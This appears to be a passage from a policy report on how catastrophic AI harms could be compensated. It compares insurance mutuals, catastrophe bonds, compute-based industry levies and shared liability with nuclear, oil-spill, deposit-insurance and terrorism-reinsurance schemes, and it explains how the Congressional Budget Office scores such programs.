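The two figures on exclusions show what insurers may do, but insurers have done less so far. The 80% counts requests, so it doesn't measure how many policies now exclude AI. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that AIG, one of the largest American insurers, told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion immediately. Its competitor WR Berkley proposed much broader wording, which would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. In January 2026, the company that writes standard policy language for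 most American commercial insurers published ready-made exclusions for generative AI, which other insurers can now easily adopt. CSIS thinks the next round of renewals could be the first in which AI exclusions are normal.

These exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI. They affect developers indirectly, because a business without cover has more reason to try to recover its losses from the company that built the model.

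Specialist insurers, by contrast, are expanding cover for AI risks. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and Munich Re has tested a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance. But their policy limits are small. A broker assembling $2 billion of cover for one developer from $50 million policies would need 40 insurers, all willing to commit their maximum to that company.

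Whether developers could comply with a mandate depends on how much coverage it requires. Trout expects several insurers to compete to offer $100 million of coverage, but thinks supply would run out at roughly $500 million. Kevin Kalinich of Aon gave a similar figure, telling the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, as aicentral reports.

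Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses AI cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards, but expect that developers would still need other arrangements for society-wide harms. A legislature that wanted a $2 billion limit sooner could phase it in, starting near $300 million, or help create a new source of cover.

### Mutuals and compulsory pools

Trout would encourage frontier developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear operators did with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Because a mutual returns its surplus to its members, cover should cost less over time. Members would also pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a reason to watch one another. Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist add in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) that a mutual could enforce standards, have members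 review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Dattani, Trout and Kvist all work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from a larger market.

A mutual would start with little money. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover for $150 million a year, it would collect $750 million in its first year, and a single full claim would leave it $1.25 billion short. It would need capital from its members at the start, cover from reinsurers, or the right to charge members after a loss. A court ruling or a new kind of attack could also lead to claims from all five members at once. Anthropic could easily afford its share of the starting capital, but a smaller developer might have trouble. Because the members are rivals, they might face antitrust scrutiny if they set safety rules together.

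If developers would not cooperate, Trout would have the government threaten them with a joint underwriting association. Regulators set up this kind of insurance pool when the ordinary market will not cover a risk, and they can force insurers to join. Trout treats it as a threat because he expects it to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent losses. But it would draw on the capital of the whole insurance industry instead of a handful of AI companies, which may matter more to victims than the higher premiums.

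### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors instead of insurers. Reinsurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI.

A developer that wanted $500 million of cover would set up a separate legal entity called a special purpose vehicle. Investors would buy $500 million of bonds from the vehicle, which would hold their money as collateral in safe assets such as Treasury bills. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a disaster met the conditions in the contract, known as the trigger, before the bonds matured, the vehicle would release some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount. Otherwise, they would get their $500 million back at maturity.

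The bond's main advantage for a mandate is its collateral. An insurer might be bankrupt when victims need to be paid, but the bond's money is already in the vehicle, where the developer's other creditors cannot reach it.

AI Frontiers calculates the coupon from the expected loss. If investors expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year, they will want that 2% plus another 8% to 12%, or four to six times the expected loss, for taking on a poorly understood risk. The total coupon of 10% to 14% would be $50 million to $70 million a year on a $500 million bond. This is more than the 6% to 10% that insurers quoted to Trout.

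The choice of trigger is harder. There are three main types:

- A court's award of damages matches what victims are owed, but it can take years, and investors' money stays tied up in the meantime.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of computing power, allows a quick payment. It may also pay out when little damage has occurred, or pay nothing after a terrible harm that the contract did not describe.
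- An index of AI losses across the industry avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow when a measurable event occurs and releasing it when a court rules. A mandate would need a similar arrangement because its purpose is to pay judgments. The bond would also have to hold the collateral past its maturity date while a case was open, which could be a long time. California, for example, sued over the Hugging Face break-in four months after the attack, and no court has ruled on the suit yet.

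AI Frontiers would reward safety by adding to the coupon a surcharge that rose or fell with an independent index of each developer's practices. It compares this index to a credit rating, which is awkward because Weil cites credit-rating agencies as a warning. But investors would have their own money at stake and could reject a rating they did not believe. They still would not know which safeguards matter, the problem Schwarcz and Wolff identify.

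The first bonds would cover little of the most extreme losses. AI Frontiers assumes that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral in total, or $70 million to $100 million per developer. That is well within what insurers might already sell. The starting figure is low for companies this rich, and the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, according to AI Frontiers. A $2 billion bond would cost one developer $200 million to $280 million a year, which Anthropic could pay from its cash without much difficulty.

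Investors' willingness to buy the bonds is the more serious limit. Investors like hurricane bonds because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, so the bonds lose money at different times from their other holdings. An AI catastrophe would probably push down technology shares at the same time as it wiped out an AI catastrophe bond. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but they would want a higher coupon to cover the cost.

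AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk of catastrophe was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean that investors already owned too many AI shares, or disliked a trigger that no court had tested. A regulator could learn more by asking the investors who turned the bonds down what coupon they would have accepted, and how much of that coupon would have been compensation for the risk of the catastrophe itself.

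## Industry funds and contributions tied to computing power

A mutual pays for its members' accidents only up to the limit they chose to buy. A legislature could go further and make the whole industry pay when one developer cannot. Such a scheme might fill two gaps in compensation in the hypothetical worm example. If the developer had no insurance, its $6 billion in assets would leave $10 billion of the $16 billion judgment unpaid. Another $4 billion of damage never became part of the judgment.

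The industry could pay into a fund before any harm occurs, through an advance levy, or pay only afterwards, through a retrospective assessment. No AI law provides for either, so the evidence comes from nuclear power, oil shipping and banking.

### Paying before or after the harm

Suppose three other developers had to pay the $10 billion. If an advance levy had already filled a fund, victims could receive money as soon as somebody had checked their claims. Under a retrospective assessment, victims would have to wait while the developers received their bills, probably disputed them, and raised the money.

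The fund pays faster because its capital is held in reserve. If that capital earned 4% a year in safe bonds while the developers could earn 10% on it in their own businesses, they would forgo $600 million a year in returns. With a 2% chance of the worm each year, the fund would pay out an average of only $200 million a year.

A retrospective assessment avoids that cost but may fall due when the fund's members can least afford it. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, note that charging members after a crisis adds to their existing troubles. An AI disaster that bankrupted one developer could easily scare customers and lenders away from the others.

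| | Advance levy | Retrospective assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of payment | Fast, once the fund is full | Slower, because members have to raise the money |
| Idle capital | A great deal | Almost none |
| Why the money might be missing | The disaster comes before the fund is full | The disaster has also weakened the members |
| Incentive for safety | The yearly charge can rise and fall with a developer's own risk | Members lose money when another member has an accident |

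Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer advance funding for AI, partly because they expect companies to accept risk-based charges more readily when they pay beforehand. They concede that advance funding can collect more than the industry turns out to need.

### How Price-Anderson works

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the best-known retrospective scheme. It covers large American reactors with two layers of private money. The figures below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

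The first layer is ordinary insurance. The owner of each nuclear site buys $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers. In 2025 the average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, or 0.22% of the limit. Insurers quoted Trout 6% to 10% for catastrophic AI cover.

If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. For damage of *D* million dollars, each reactor's assessment is

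*min((D − 500) / 95, 158)*

A $5 billion accident would therefore cost about $47 million per reactor, and a company with 20 reactors would owe $947 million even if the accident happened at another company's plant. This second layer provides at most about $15 billion. Trout and colleagues put it at about $13 billion, but the commission's figure is more current. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, owners can owe a surcharge of up to 5%, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.

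Reactor owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the industry would pay at most about $2.3 billion a year. Collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years. The limit makes it less likely that one accident will bankrupt several owners, but victims may wait longer for compensation.

Above $16.3 billion, the industry owes nothing more. For large reactors, the act then requires Congress to consider whether victims need more relief, but it does not specify where the money would come from. This is a weaker commitment than the government-paid third layer that Trout and colleagues describe. In the terms used for AI, most of the top layer remains an implicit liability. For reactors below 100 megawatts, however, the government pays for damage above the required insurance, up to a total of $560 million.

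The act also simplifies lawsuits. Reactor owners take on all liability for damage to the public, even if a supplier was at fault, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most of their legal defenses. Victims therefore know whom to sue. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers know which policy will pay.

The first layer paid quickly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families cash for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use, and the families returned several thousand dollars. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. No American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how reliably the owners would pay.

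### Whether the liability cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get assured money, perhaps sooner than through an ordinary lawsuit, at little cost to taxpayers. The industry still regards the cap as a condition for building new reactors.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster shows how much damage the cap could leave uncovered. The disaster released radiation from three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, because owners would face a separate assessment for each of the three damaged reactors.

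The subsidy's value depends on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody can measure well. Suppose an accident at a single reactor did $90 billion of damage, $73.7 billion more than the cap. If the yearly chance were one in 100,000, the uncovered loss would average $737,000 per reactor per year, about two-thirds of the usual insurance premium. At one in a million, it would average $74,000.

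Some of that loss would go unpaid even without a cap. An owner with $5 billion in assets could not pay $90 billion, so its victims receive more under Price-Anderson, which adds other owners' money. An owner with $60 billion could have paid much more than $16.3 billion, so the cap subsidizes that company. Leading AI developers may be rich enough to benefit in the same way. A cap copied from nuclear power would protect most of Anthropic's $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments from victims' claims.

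In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout recommended a cap on AI developers' liability, but would set it well above what they could be expected to pay. Within the cap, developers alone would be liable, regardless of fault. He argues that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would probably just reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. That is a weak objection to a higher cap if some of that activity isn't worth its risk, since reducing it would be a benefit.

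Trout and colleagues add that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net revenue. This suggests that the program has not yet cost taxpayers a fortune, but it is little evidence of the cap's value, because any insurer of rare disasters looks profitable until one happens.

### Two AI proposals that fill different gaps

Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose "AI guarantee schemes", modeled on the funds that protect bank depositors, to compensate people who could not win a lawsuit or for whom suing would be too complicated or expensive. Some victims could not win because, in most legal systems, a defendant pays only for foreseeable harm, and some machine-learning systems behave in ways that nobody could have foreseen. Each scheme would cover one field, such as health care or finance, and an existing regulator would run it. Victims who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

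AI companies would have to take part, because a voluntary fund would mainly attract the riskiest ones. They would pay in advance according to their risk, and taxpayers and users would contribute nothing. Erdélyi and Erdélyi suggested estimating contributions from the damages that victims might have won in court. They thought a crisis large enough to drain the fund was very unlikely, so they saw little need to collect more from companies afterwards. That assumption is harder to accept in 2026, when insurers worry that one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once.

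Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a frontier AI developer loses in court and cannot pay in full, the other frontier developers cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from measures such as computing power, parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model) and revenue from AI products. Friedman borrows the basic structure from state insurance guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor.

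In the worm example, the guarantee scheme might pay the $4 billion that never reached a judgment, and shared residual liability would pay the $10 billion that the developer could not. The two proposals could work together. Friedman's proposal depends much more on liability law, as he accepts, because if courts rarely hold developers liable, their rivals will rarely owe anything.

Friedman would normally make the responsible developer use up its own assets first, so that it could not take risks with its rivals' money. He considers exceptions, such as for a company close to a major safety breakthrough, whose failure might leave everyone worse off. The fund could treat the money as a loan to the company. These exceptions look dangerous because every leading developer could claim to be close to a breakthrough. Trout observes that administrations of both parties increasingly regard the industry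 as critical to national security. An official with the power to rescue a developer would come under great pressure to use it.

In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) suggests a third approach, based on a Vermont law that charges large emitters of greenhouse gases for the state's climate costs. If AI contributed to a rise in cyberattacks, a state could bill developers for part of its recovery spending without waiting for one of them to go bankrupt. Frazier thinks the small number of leading developers could make it easier to divide the bill, but he admits it is a big assumption that attacks can be traced to particular models. Vermont also faced possible constitutional challenges because its law charges companies for conduct that was legal at the time. Developers would have a weaker complaint if the law established the assessment before the harm occurred.

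### Charges on compute, chips and tokens

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed many charges on the resources AI uses, but the money would mostly go to other purposes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on computer equipment, cloud computing and tokens (the small pieces of text or other data that models process), as well as tariffs on AI chips.

- The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress on 6 August, would tax tokens or AI revenue. The starting rates are 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue, whichever raises more, and they would rise with unemployment, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. The money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care.
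- Another House bill would charge large data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Its sponsor expects $1.76 billion a year, which could pay for affordable housing and the cleanup of hazardous waste, among other things, as Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports.
- *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) recommends taxing the computing power used to run models and giving the proceeds to displaced workers.
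- *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes paying for AI oversight among the purposes of a tax.

None of these would compensate people injured by AI. Trout's proposed fee on very large training runs comes closest to a compute charge for that purpose. It would pay for government cover of disasters, but the amount would depend on each run's estimated risk.

The tax bills show how quickly an advance levy could fill a fund. If covered developers had $100 billion in annual revenue, a 3% charge would raise $10 billion in a little over three years, while the electricity charge would take almost six. An industry this large would probably find it easier to raise the money than to agree on how to divide the cost.

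### How other industries divide the bill

Price-Anderson divides the cost of its second layer of coverage equally among reactors of at least 100 megawatts. This is simple, but a 100-megawatt reactor owes as much as one ten times larger, and a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would owe nothing to that layer. A compute threshold would similarly give AI developers an incentive to stay just below it.

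The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage bases about nine-tenths of its contributions on reactor capacity. A member country owes 300 special drawing rights (an international reserve unit worth somewhat more than a dollar) for every megawatt of thermal capacity, so a 3,000-megawatt reactor adds roughly $1.2 million to its country's contribution. Countries divide the rest according to their shares of the United Nations budget, so even members without reactors may pay something. Members owe the money only after the damage from an accident exceeds the compensation that the affected country itself provides.

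The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the convention would add only about $57 million to the money available for a nuclear accident in the United States. Dividing the American contribution among nuclear suppliers has been difficult. Congress decided in 2007 that they should pay it, but the Department of Energy was still developing the formula in February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

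The international oil pollution funds charge a fixed amount per tonne to any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year. If the funds needed $150 million and receivers had reported 1.5 billion tonnes, each would pay ten cents a tonne. The shipowner and its insurer pay first, and the funds cover losses above the shipowner's liability limit. The United States relies instead on its own Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which collects a tax on each barrel.

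A company that receives oil pays the same contribution whether the tankers it hires are run carefully or carelessly. Deposit insurance premiums depend more on risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, charges banks on their assets minus their equity, roughly the amount they have borrowed. Under the schedule that took effect in 2023, the annual rate ranges from 2.5 to 42 cents per $100, depending on measures such as capital, loan quality and examiners' ratings. A bank charged on $100 billion could owe between $25 million and $420 million a year.

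The FDIC's experience also shows that an advance levy may not be enough. Its fund ran out during the financial crisis, and in 2009 the agency made banks pay three years of premiums early. After two large banks failed in 2023, the agency rescued uninsured depositors, so it imposed a special assessment on each bank's uninsured deposits above $5 billion, which divided the cost in a way the ordinary formula could not have.

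| Scheme | What the charge depends on | When members pay | Do safer members pay less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson's second layer | Number of large reactors | After an accident | No |
| Nuclear convention | Mainly reactor capacity | After an accident | No |
| International oil pollution funds | Oil received by sea | Mostly after a spill | No |
| US deposit insurance | Borrowing, adjusted for risk | Before a failure, and sometimes after | Yes |

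### Splitting $10 billion among three developers

The same choice would move billions of dollars between AI developers. In the worm case, three surviving developers have to cover the $10 billion that the responsible one could not pay. The first accounts for 60% of their combined training compute, the second for 30% and the third for 10%. Their shares of combined revenue are 40%, 40% and 20%.

| How the law divides the assessment | First developer | Second developer | Third developer |
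|---|---|---|---|
| By compute | $6 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| By revenue | $4 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Half by each | $5 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| By compute, after the first developer halves its compute | $4.3 billion | $4.3 billion | $1.4 billion |

In the last row, the first developer trains an equally capable model with half the compute. The three developers now use 30, 30 and 10 units instead of 60, 30 and 10, so their shares are about 43%, 43% and 14%. The first developer saves $1.7 billion, and the other two together pay that much more, although they have changed nothing.

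Using more compute for safety would instead raise a developer's contribution. If the second developer increased its compute from 30 units to 40 by training its model to resist misuse, and the others stayed at 60 and 10, its bill would rise from $3 billion to about $3.6 billion. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses this problem, among others, and seeks rules that do not discourage developers from reducing risk. A fund could exclude compute used for safety, but developers would then have a reason to label ordinary training as safety work.

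A risk multiplier like the FDIC's would deal with safety more directly. If the first developer had a multiplier of 0.5 for strong safeguards, the second had 1, and the third had 2 for weak safeguards, their weighted compute would be 30, 30 and 20. They would owe $3.75 billion, $3.75 billion and $2.5 billion. The third developer would owe two and a half times as much as it would without the multiplier, which might well persuade it to improve. But bank examiners can check loans and capital against a long record of failures, while experts still disagree about which AI safeguards work. The multiplier could therefore be based on a poor test, which could make it worse than having none.

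Any formula also needs a rule for members that cannot pay. Under the plain compute formula, the third developer owes $1 billion. If it had only $400 million, victims could be left $600 million short, or the other two developers could be required to pay another $400 million and $200 million. A yearly limit on contributions, like Price-Anderson's, would make such failures rarer but would slow compensation.

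### What computing power measures and misses

Compute is an attractive basis for contributions because regulators can measure it before any harm occurs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that a training run of 10²⁶ operations has become a common threshold for additional scrutiny, and that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year. Auditing so few runs is manageable. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) calls training compute one of the most reliable measures available for estimating a model's performance and possible risks.

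Compute is still only a proxy, and efficiency gains weaken it, as the first developer's saving shows. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, weakens it further. Suppose the first developer used its 60-unit model to train a 6-unit model that was nearly as capable, and sold only the small one. If the formula counted only the compute used for models on sale, the developer's bill would fall from $6 billion to $1.3 billion. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would count all the upstream compute, including the larger model's, raising the bill to about $6.2 billion. This closes the loophole when one company trains both models, but it works less well if a competitor distills the larger model without permission and hides the source.

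Training compute also doesn't reflect how much people use a model. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about six operations per parameter for every token of training data, and two for every token it processes afterwards. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes as much compute to run as it took to train once it has processed 45 trillion tokens. If customers used that much every month, serving them for a year would take twelve times as much compute as training. A second developer with an identical model but almost no customers would probably be much less likely to cause widespread harm, but would pay the same under a formula based on training compute.

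*AI Agents Should be Regulated* also discusses the compute used to run models. Charging for that compute as well would capture heavy use, but it would charge the same for a million recipe requests as for a million attempts to break into computers. Basing contributions on revenue has a similar weakness, and developers can lower their revenue by giving a product away.

Parameter count seems the weakest of Friedman's three measures. He warns that safety rules with a fixed parameter threshold could become outdated as new designs make smaller models dangerous, and the same objection applies to his formula. The shorter version of his proposal, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, mentions only compute and revenue. Combining compute, usage and revenue would make the measure harder to manipulate than using any one of them, but it would still reflect the size of a developer's business much better than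 how careful the developer is.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

Anyone can run an open-weight model without paying or reporting how much they use it. A formula based on revenue would charge the developer little or nothing, while one based on computing power could charge a nonprofit lab that had no income. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. Sharing responsibility for other companies' accidents could deter open-source developers even more.

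If developers who release their models openly were exempt, one could release a powerful model and leave the fund while people continued to use it. The Price-Anderson pool for nuclear reactors offers a partial solution. One of its 95 reactors, San Onofre Unit 1 in California, no longer operates but still participates. An AI fund could similarly keep developers in the pool for several years after an open release and charge small organizations less.

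Foreign developers are harder to bring into a compensation fund. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models from every country. He did not explain how it would compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to take part, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. A fund would face the same difficulty, and would need developers' money as well as access to their models. It also could not easily audit foreign companies' reported training compute.

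The oil funds collect from the company that receives the oil, wherever the tanker comes from. An AI fund could likewise cover foreign models by charging the domestic cloud companies and large businesses that run them, based on tokens or computing time. Small users who run models on their own machines would not pay, much as small oil receivers do not. The charge would at least stop American developers from paying for every large commercial user of a foreign model, though the foreign developer would have no direct reason to make the model safer.

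### Whether rivals would watch one another or collude

Sharing liability gives developers a financial interest in one another's safety. The $100 million precaution that halved the yearly chance of the worm saved its developer only $60 million a year. If three rivals had to cover the unpaid $10 billion, the precaution would save them another $100 million a year. With assessments based on compute, the largest rival would save $60 million of that, so it could pay the developer's $40 million shortfall and still save money. With 20 equal rivals, each would save just $5 million and might wait for another to act.

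Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices, paying for outside audits and sharing tools that detect dangerous behavior. Nuclear power provides some evidence for this. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. In one case Trout describes, after a company's managers ignored warnings, the institute took the warnings to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

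AI developers would find such inspections harder to accept. Nuclear operators at the time mostly sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by showing one another their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from one company who learned about a rival's safeguards might also learn how the rival trained its models. Independent inspectors could reduce that risk, but only if developers trusted them with trade secrets.

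Cooperation could also turn into collusion, since a group that controlled both the safety rules and the fund could set requirements that only its largest members could afford. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a competitor, has already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". Shortly afterwards, in September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

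Shared liability could also harm victims, because when every developer shares the cost of a judgment, every developer gains if the victim loses. Rivals that might once have testified against one another could share lawyers, stay quiet about incidents and lobby together for narrower liability. An antitrust exemption should therefore cover safety information but not prices, market shares or the defense of lawsuits, and members should have to report serious incidents to a regulator as well as to one another. Even then, shared liability would work best among a few developers, each with enough money at stake to watch the others, and collusion is also easiest under those conditions.

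## How a budget office scores a cost that may never arise

If Congress considered a fund or a backstop for AI harms, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), its nonpartisan budget agency, would estimate the cost before a vote. This estimate, called a score, shows how a bill would change federal spending, revenue and deficits, usually over ten years. CBO has years of practice scoring terrorism insurance, which is hard to estimate for the same reason, because the government may pay nothing for decades and then owe tens of billions of dollars. Congress did not design any of the programs described here for AI.

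### Averaging over every outcome

Suppose the government promises to cover certain losses. In any year, analysts see a 95% chance of no claims, a 4% chance of $1 billion in claims, a 0.9% chance of $10 billion and a 0.1% chance of $100 billion. CBO would multiply each amount by its probability and add the results:

*0 + $40 million + $90 million + $100 million = $230 million a year*

On this basis, the promise would cost $1.61 billion over seven years. The actual cost will almost certainly be different. The government has a 70% chance of paying nothing in all seven years, and about a 1 in 140 chance of facing at least one $100 billion year. But a government that made many unrelated promises of this kind, and set aside the average cost of each, would roughly break even. If CBO used the most likely outcome instead, nearly every promise to pay for a catastrophe would be scored as costing nothing.

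As in the earlier catastrophe example, much of the average comes from the rarest losses: the $100 billion outcome supplies 43% of it.

CBO gets its probabilities for terrorism from the insurance industry. *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2014* (CBO, 2014) says there is "no reliable way to predict" how much damage terrorists might do in a given year. CBO's analysts talked to actuaries and reviewed the models that insurers use to set premiums. These models list possible targets, the value of what an attack could destroy, and how often attacks might happen. Experts supply many of the inputs, drawing partly on failed plots. State regulators generally require insurers to base their premiums on a widely accepted model, which constrains the estimates somewhat, but regulators cannot check them against a long record of attacks.

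CBO then estimates when the government would pay and collect the money. The federal budget records insurance on a cash basis, which means it counts money in the year it is paid or received. Claims after a disaster can take years to settle, so some of the spending falls after the budget window and is left out of the headline score.

### Who pays after a terrorist attack

The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers about $44 billion in 2014 dollars, and many of them stopped selling terrorism cover or raised its price sharply. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers and has the government pay part of the claims after a large attack. Insurers pay no premium for this help, but the Treasury later recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on commercial property and casualty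 policies, including those of businesses that never bought terrorism cover. The surcharges resemble the retrospective assessment on nuclear reactor owners, except that the government pays first and collects later.

S. 2244, a 2014 Senate bill to extend the program for seven years, shows how the parts fit together. After the Treasury secretary certified an attack, and once insured losses passed $100 million, the loss would move through these steps:

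1. Each affected insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it collected the year before on the relevant kinds of policy.
2. Above the deductibles, the government pays 85% of losses and insurers pay 15%. The bill would have moved the split to 80% and 20% by 2020.
3. Federal help stops when total losses reach $100 billion. The law does not specify who pays beyond that.
4. The Treasury compares what insurers have paid with the "industry retention amount", which the bill would have raised to $37.5 billion. If insurers have paid less than that amount, or less than the total loss where the loss is smaller, the Treasury must recover the difference from policyholders.
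5. It collects 135.5% of that difference.

Two hypothetical attacks show how differently this works for large and very large losses. Both examples assume the terms the bill would have reached in 2020.

| | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insured loss | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| Affected insurers' premiums the year before | $25 billion | $100 billion |
| Deductibles | $5 billion | $20 billion |
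| Insurers' 20% share of the rest | $3 billion | $12 billion |
| Government's 80% share of the rest | $12 billion | $48 billion |
| Amount the Treasury must recover | $12 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Surcharges at 135.5% | $16.3 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Federal payments it need not recover | nothing | $42.5 billion |

After the smaller attack, policyholders repay the Treasury in full. After the larger one, insurers have already paid $32 billion, close to the $37.5 billion retention amount, so the Treasury has to recover only the $5.5 billion difference. It could collect the rest, but CBO assumed that it would not. Taxpayers are therefore exposed mainly to the largest attacks. They would have recovered their money even after a repeat of September 11, because only about $35 billion of those losses would have qualified for the program, less than the retention amount.

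The 135.5% mostly corrects for lost tax, although it looks like a penalty. When a business pays a surcharge, it has less left for profits and wages, so the government collects less income and payroll tax. CBO estimated this loss at 25.2% to 26.2% of the surcharge, depending on the year. At 26.2%, a surcharge of $135.50 leaves the government almost exactly $100 better off.

### Why two similar bills got opposite scores

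CBO estimated that attacks would cause an average of $2.1 billion a year in insured losses that the program could cover. Nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks accounted for $650 million of that, largely because workers' compensation insurance cannot exclude them, as most policies do. After deductibles, insurers' shares and the $100 billion limit, the government's part came to about $570 million a year, or $4.0 billion over seven years.

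CBO expected the government to pay about $3.5 billion of this by the end of 2024, the last year of the window, and $460 million later. It also expected $5.4 billion in surcharges, or $4.0 billion after subtracting lost tax revenue. The bill required the Treasury to finish collecting the surcharges by the end of fiscal year 2024, so all of that revenue fell inside the window.

The House bill, H.R. 4871, would have extended the program for five years. CBO estimated that it would add about $500 million to deficits and that the Senate bill would reduce them by $460 million.

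| | S. 2244 spending | S. 2244 revenue | S. 2244 effect on deficits | H.R. 4871 spending | H.R. 4871 revenue | H.R. 4871 effect on deficits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | $3.5 billion | $4.0 billion | cuts $460 million | $3.0 billion | $2.5 billion | adds $500 million |
| After 2024 | $460 million | nothing | adds $460 million | $250 million | $1.0 billion | cuts $750 million |
| All years | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | none | $3.25 billion | $3.5 billion | cuts $250 million |

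Over all years, the order of the two bills reverses. The Senate bill appeared to save money only because the government would pay claims after the budget window closed. The House bill appeared to cost money but would have saved a little.

Timing explains the gap, since $1 billion of the House bill's revenue would have arrived after 2024 and none of the Senate bill's would have. The House bill would also have set up a body to license insurance agents across state lines, but that probably contributed little to the gap. When senators added the same body to a later version of S. 2244, CBO estimated that it would collect about $500 million in fees and cost roughly as much to run.

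CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*, published soon after the program lapsed at the end of 2014, tested how much the collection schedule matters. By then S. 2244 was a six-year extension with surcharges of up to 140%. CBO estimated that it would cut deficits by $450 million over ten years and by about $120 million over all years. Giving the Treasury ten years after each attack to collect, instead of a 2024 deadline, would raise the bill's ten-year cost by about $1 billion, almost exactly the difference between the two original scores. The bill's cost over all years would barely change.

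The surcharge rate matters about as much. If the Treasury recovered only 100% of its payments, the program would have a net cost of about $900 million because of the lost tax revenue.

Under a 2010 pay-as-you-go law, the White House keeps a running tally of how new laws change the deficit, and it must cut some spending if the tally shows a net cost. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to care whether a bill is scored as a saving or a cost, even when the result depends only on a collection date.

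### What happens if nobody collects the surcharges

Congress renewed the program in 2015 and again in 2019. In the working paper *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget*, CBO analysts Beider and Torregrosa (2020) conclude that the program now saves the government money on average. Unless an attack were improbably large, surcharges would bring in more than the government had paid out. But they warn that the government could lose money if policymakers responded to an attack by changing the law and not collecting the surcharges.

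A small chance that Congress would waive the surcharges would be enough to eliminate the saving. In 2014, CBO estimated that the six-year bill would raise about $3.5 billion and save about $120 million over all years. If waivers reduced the revenue by 4%, the saving would be gone. If they reduced it by a quarter, the program would cost roughly $750 million.

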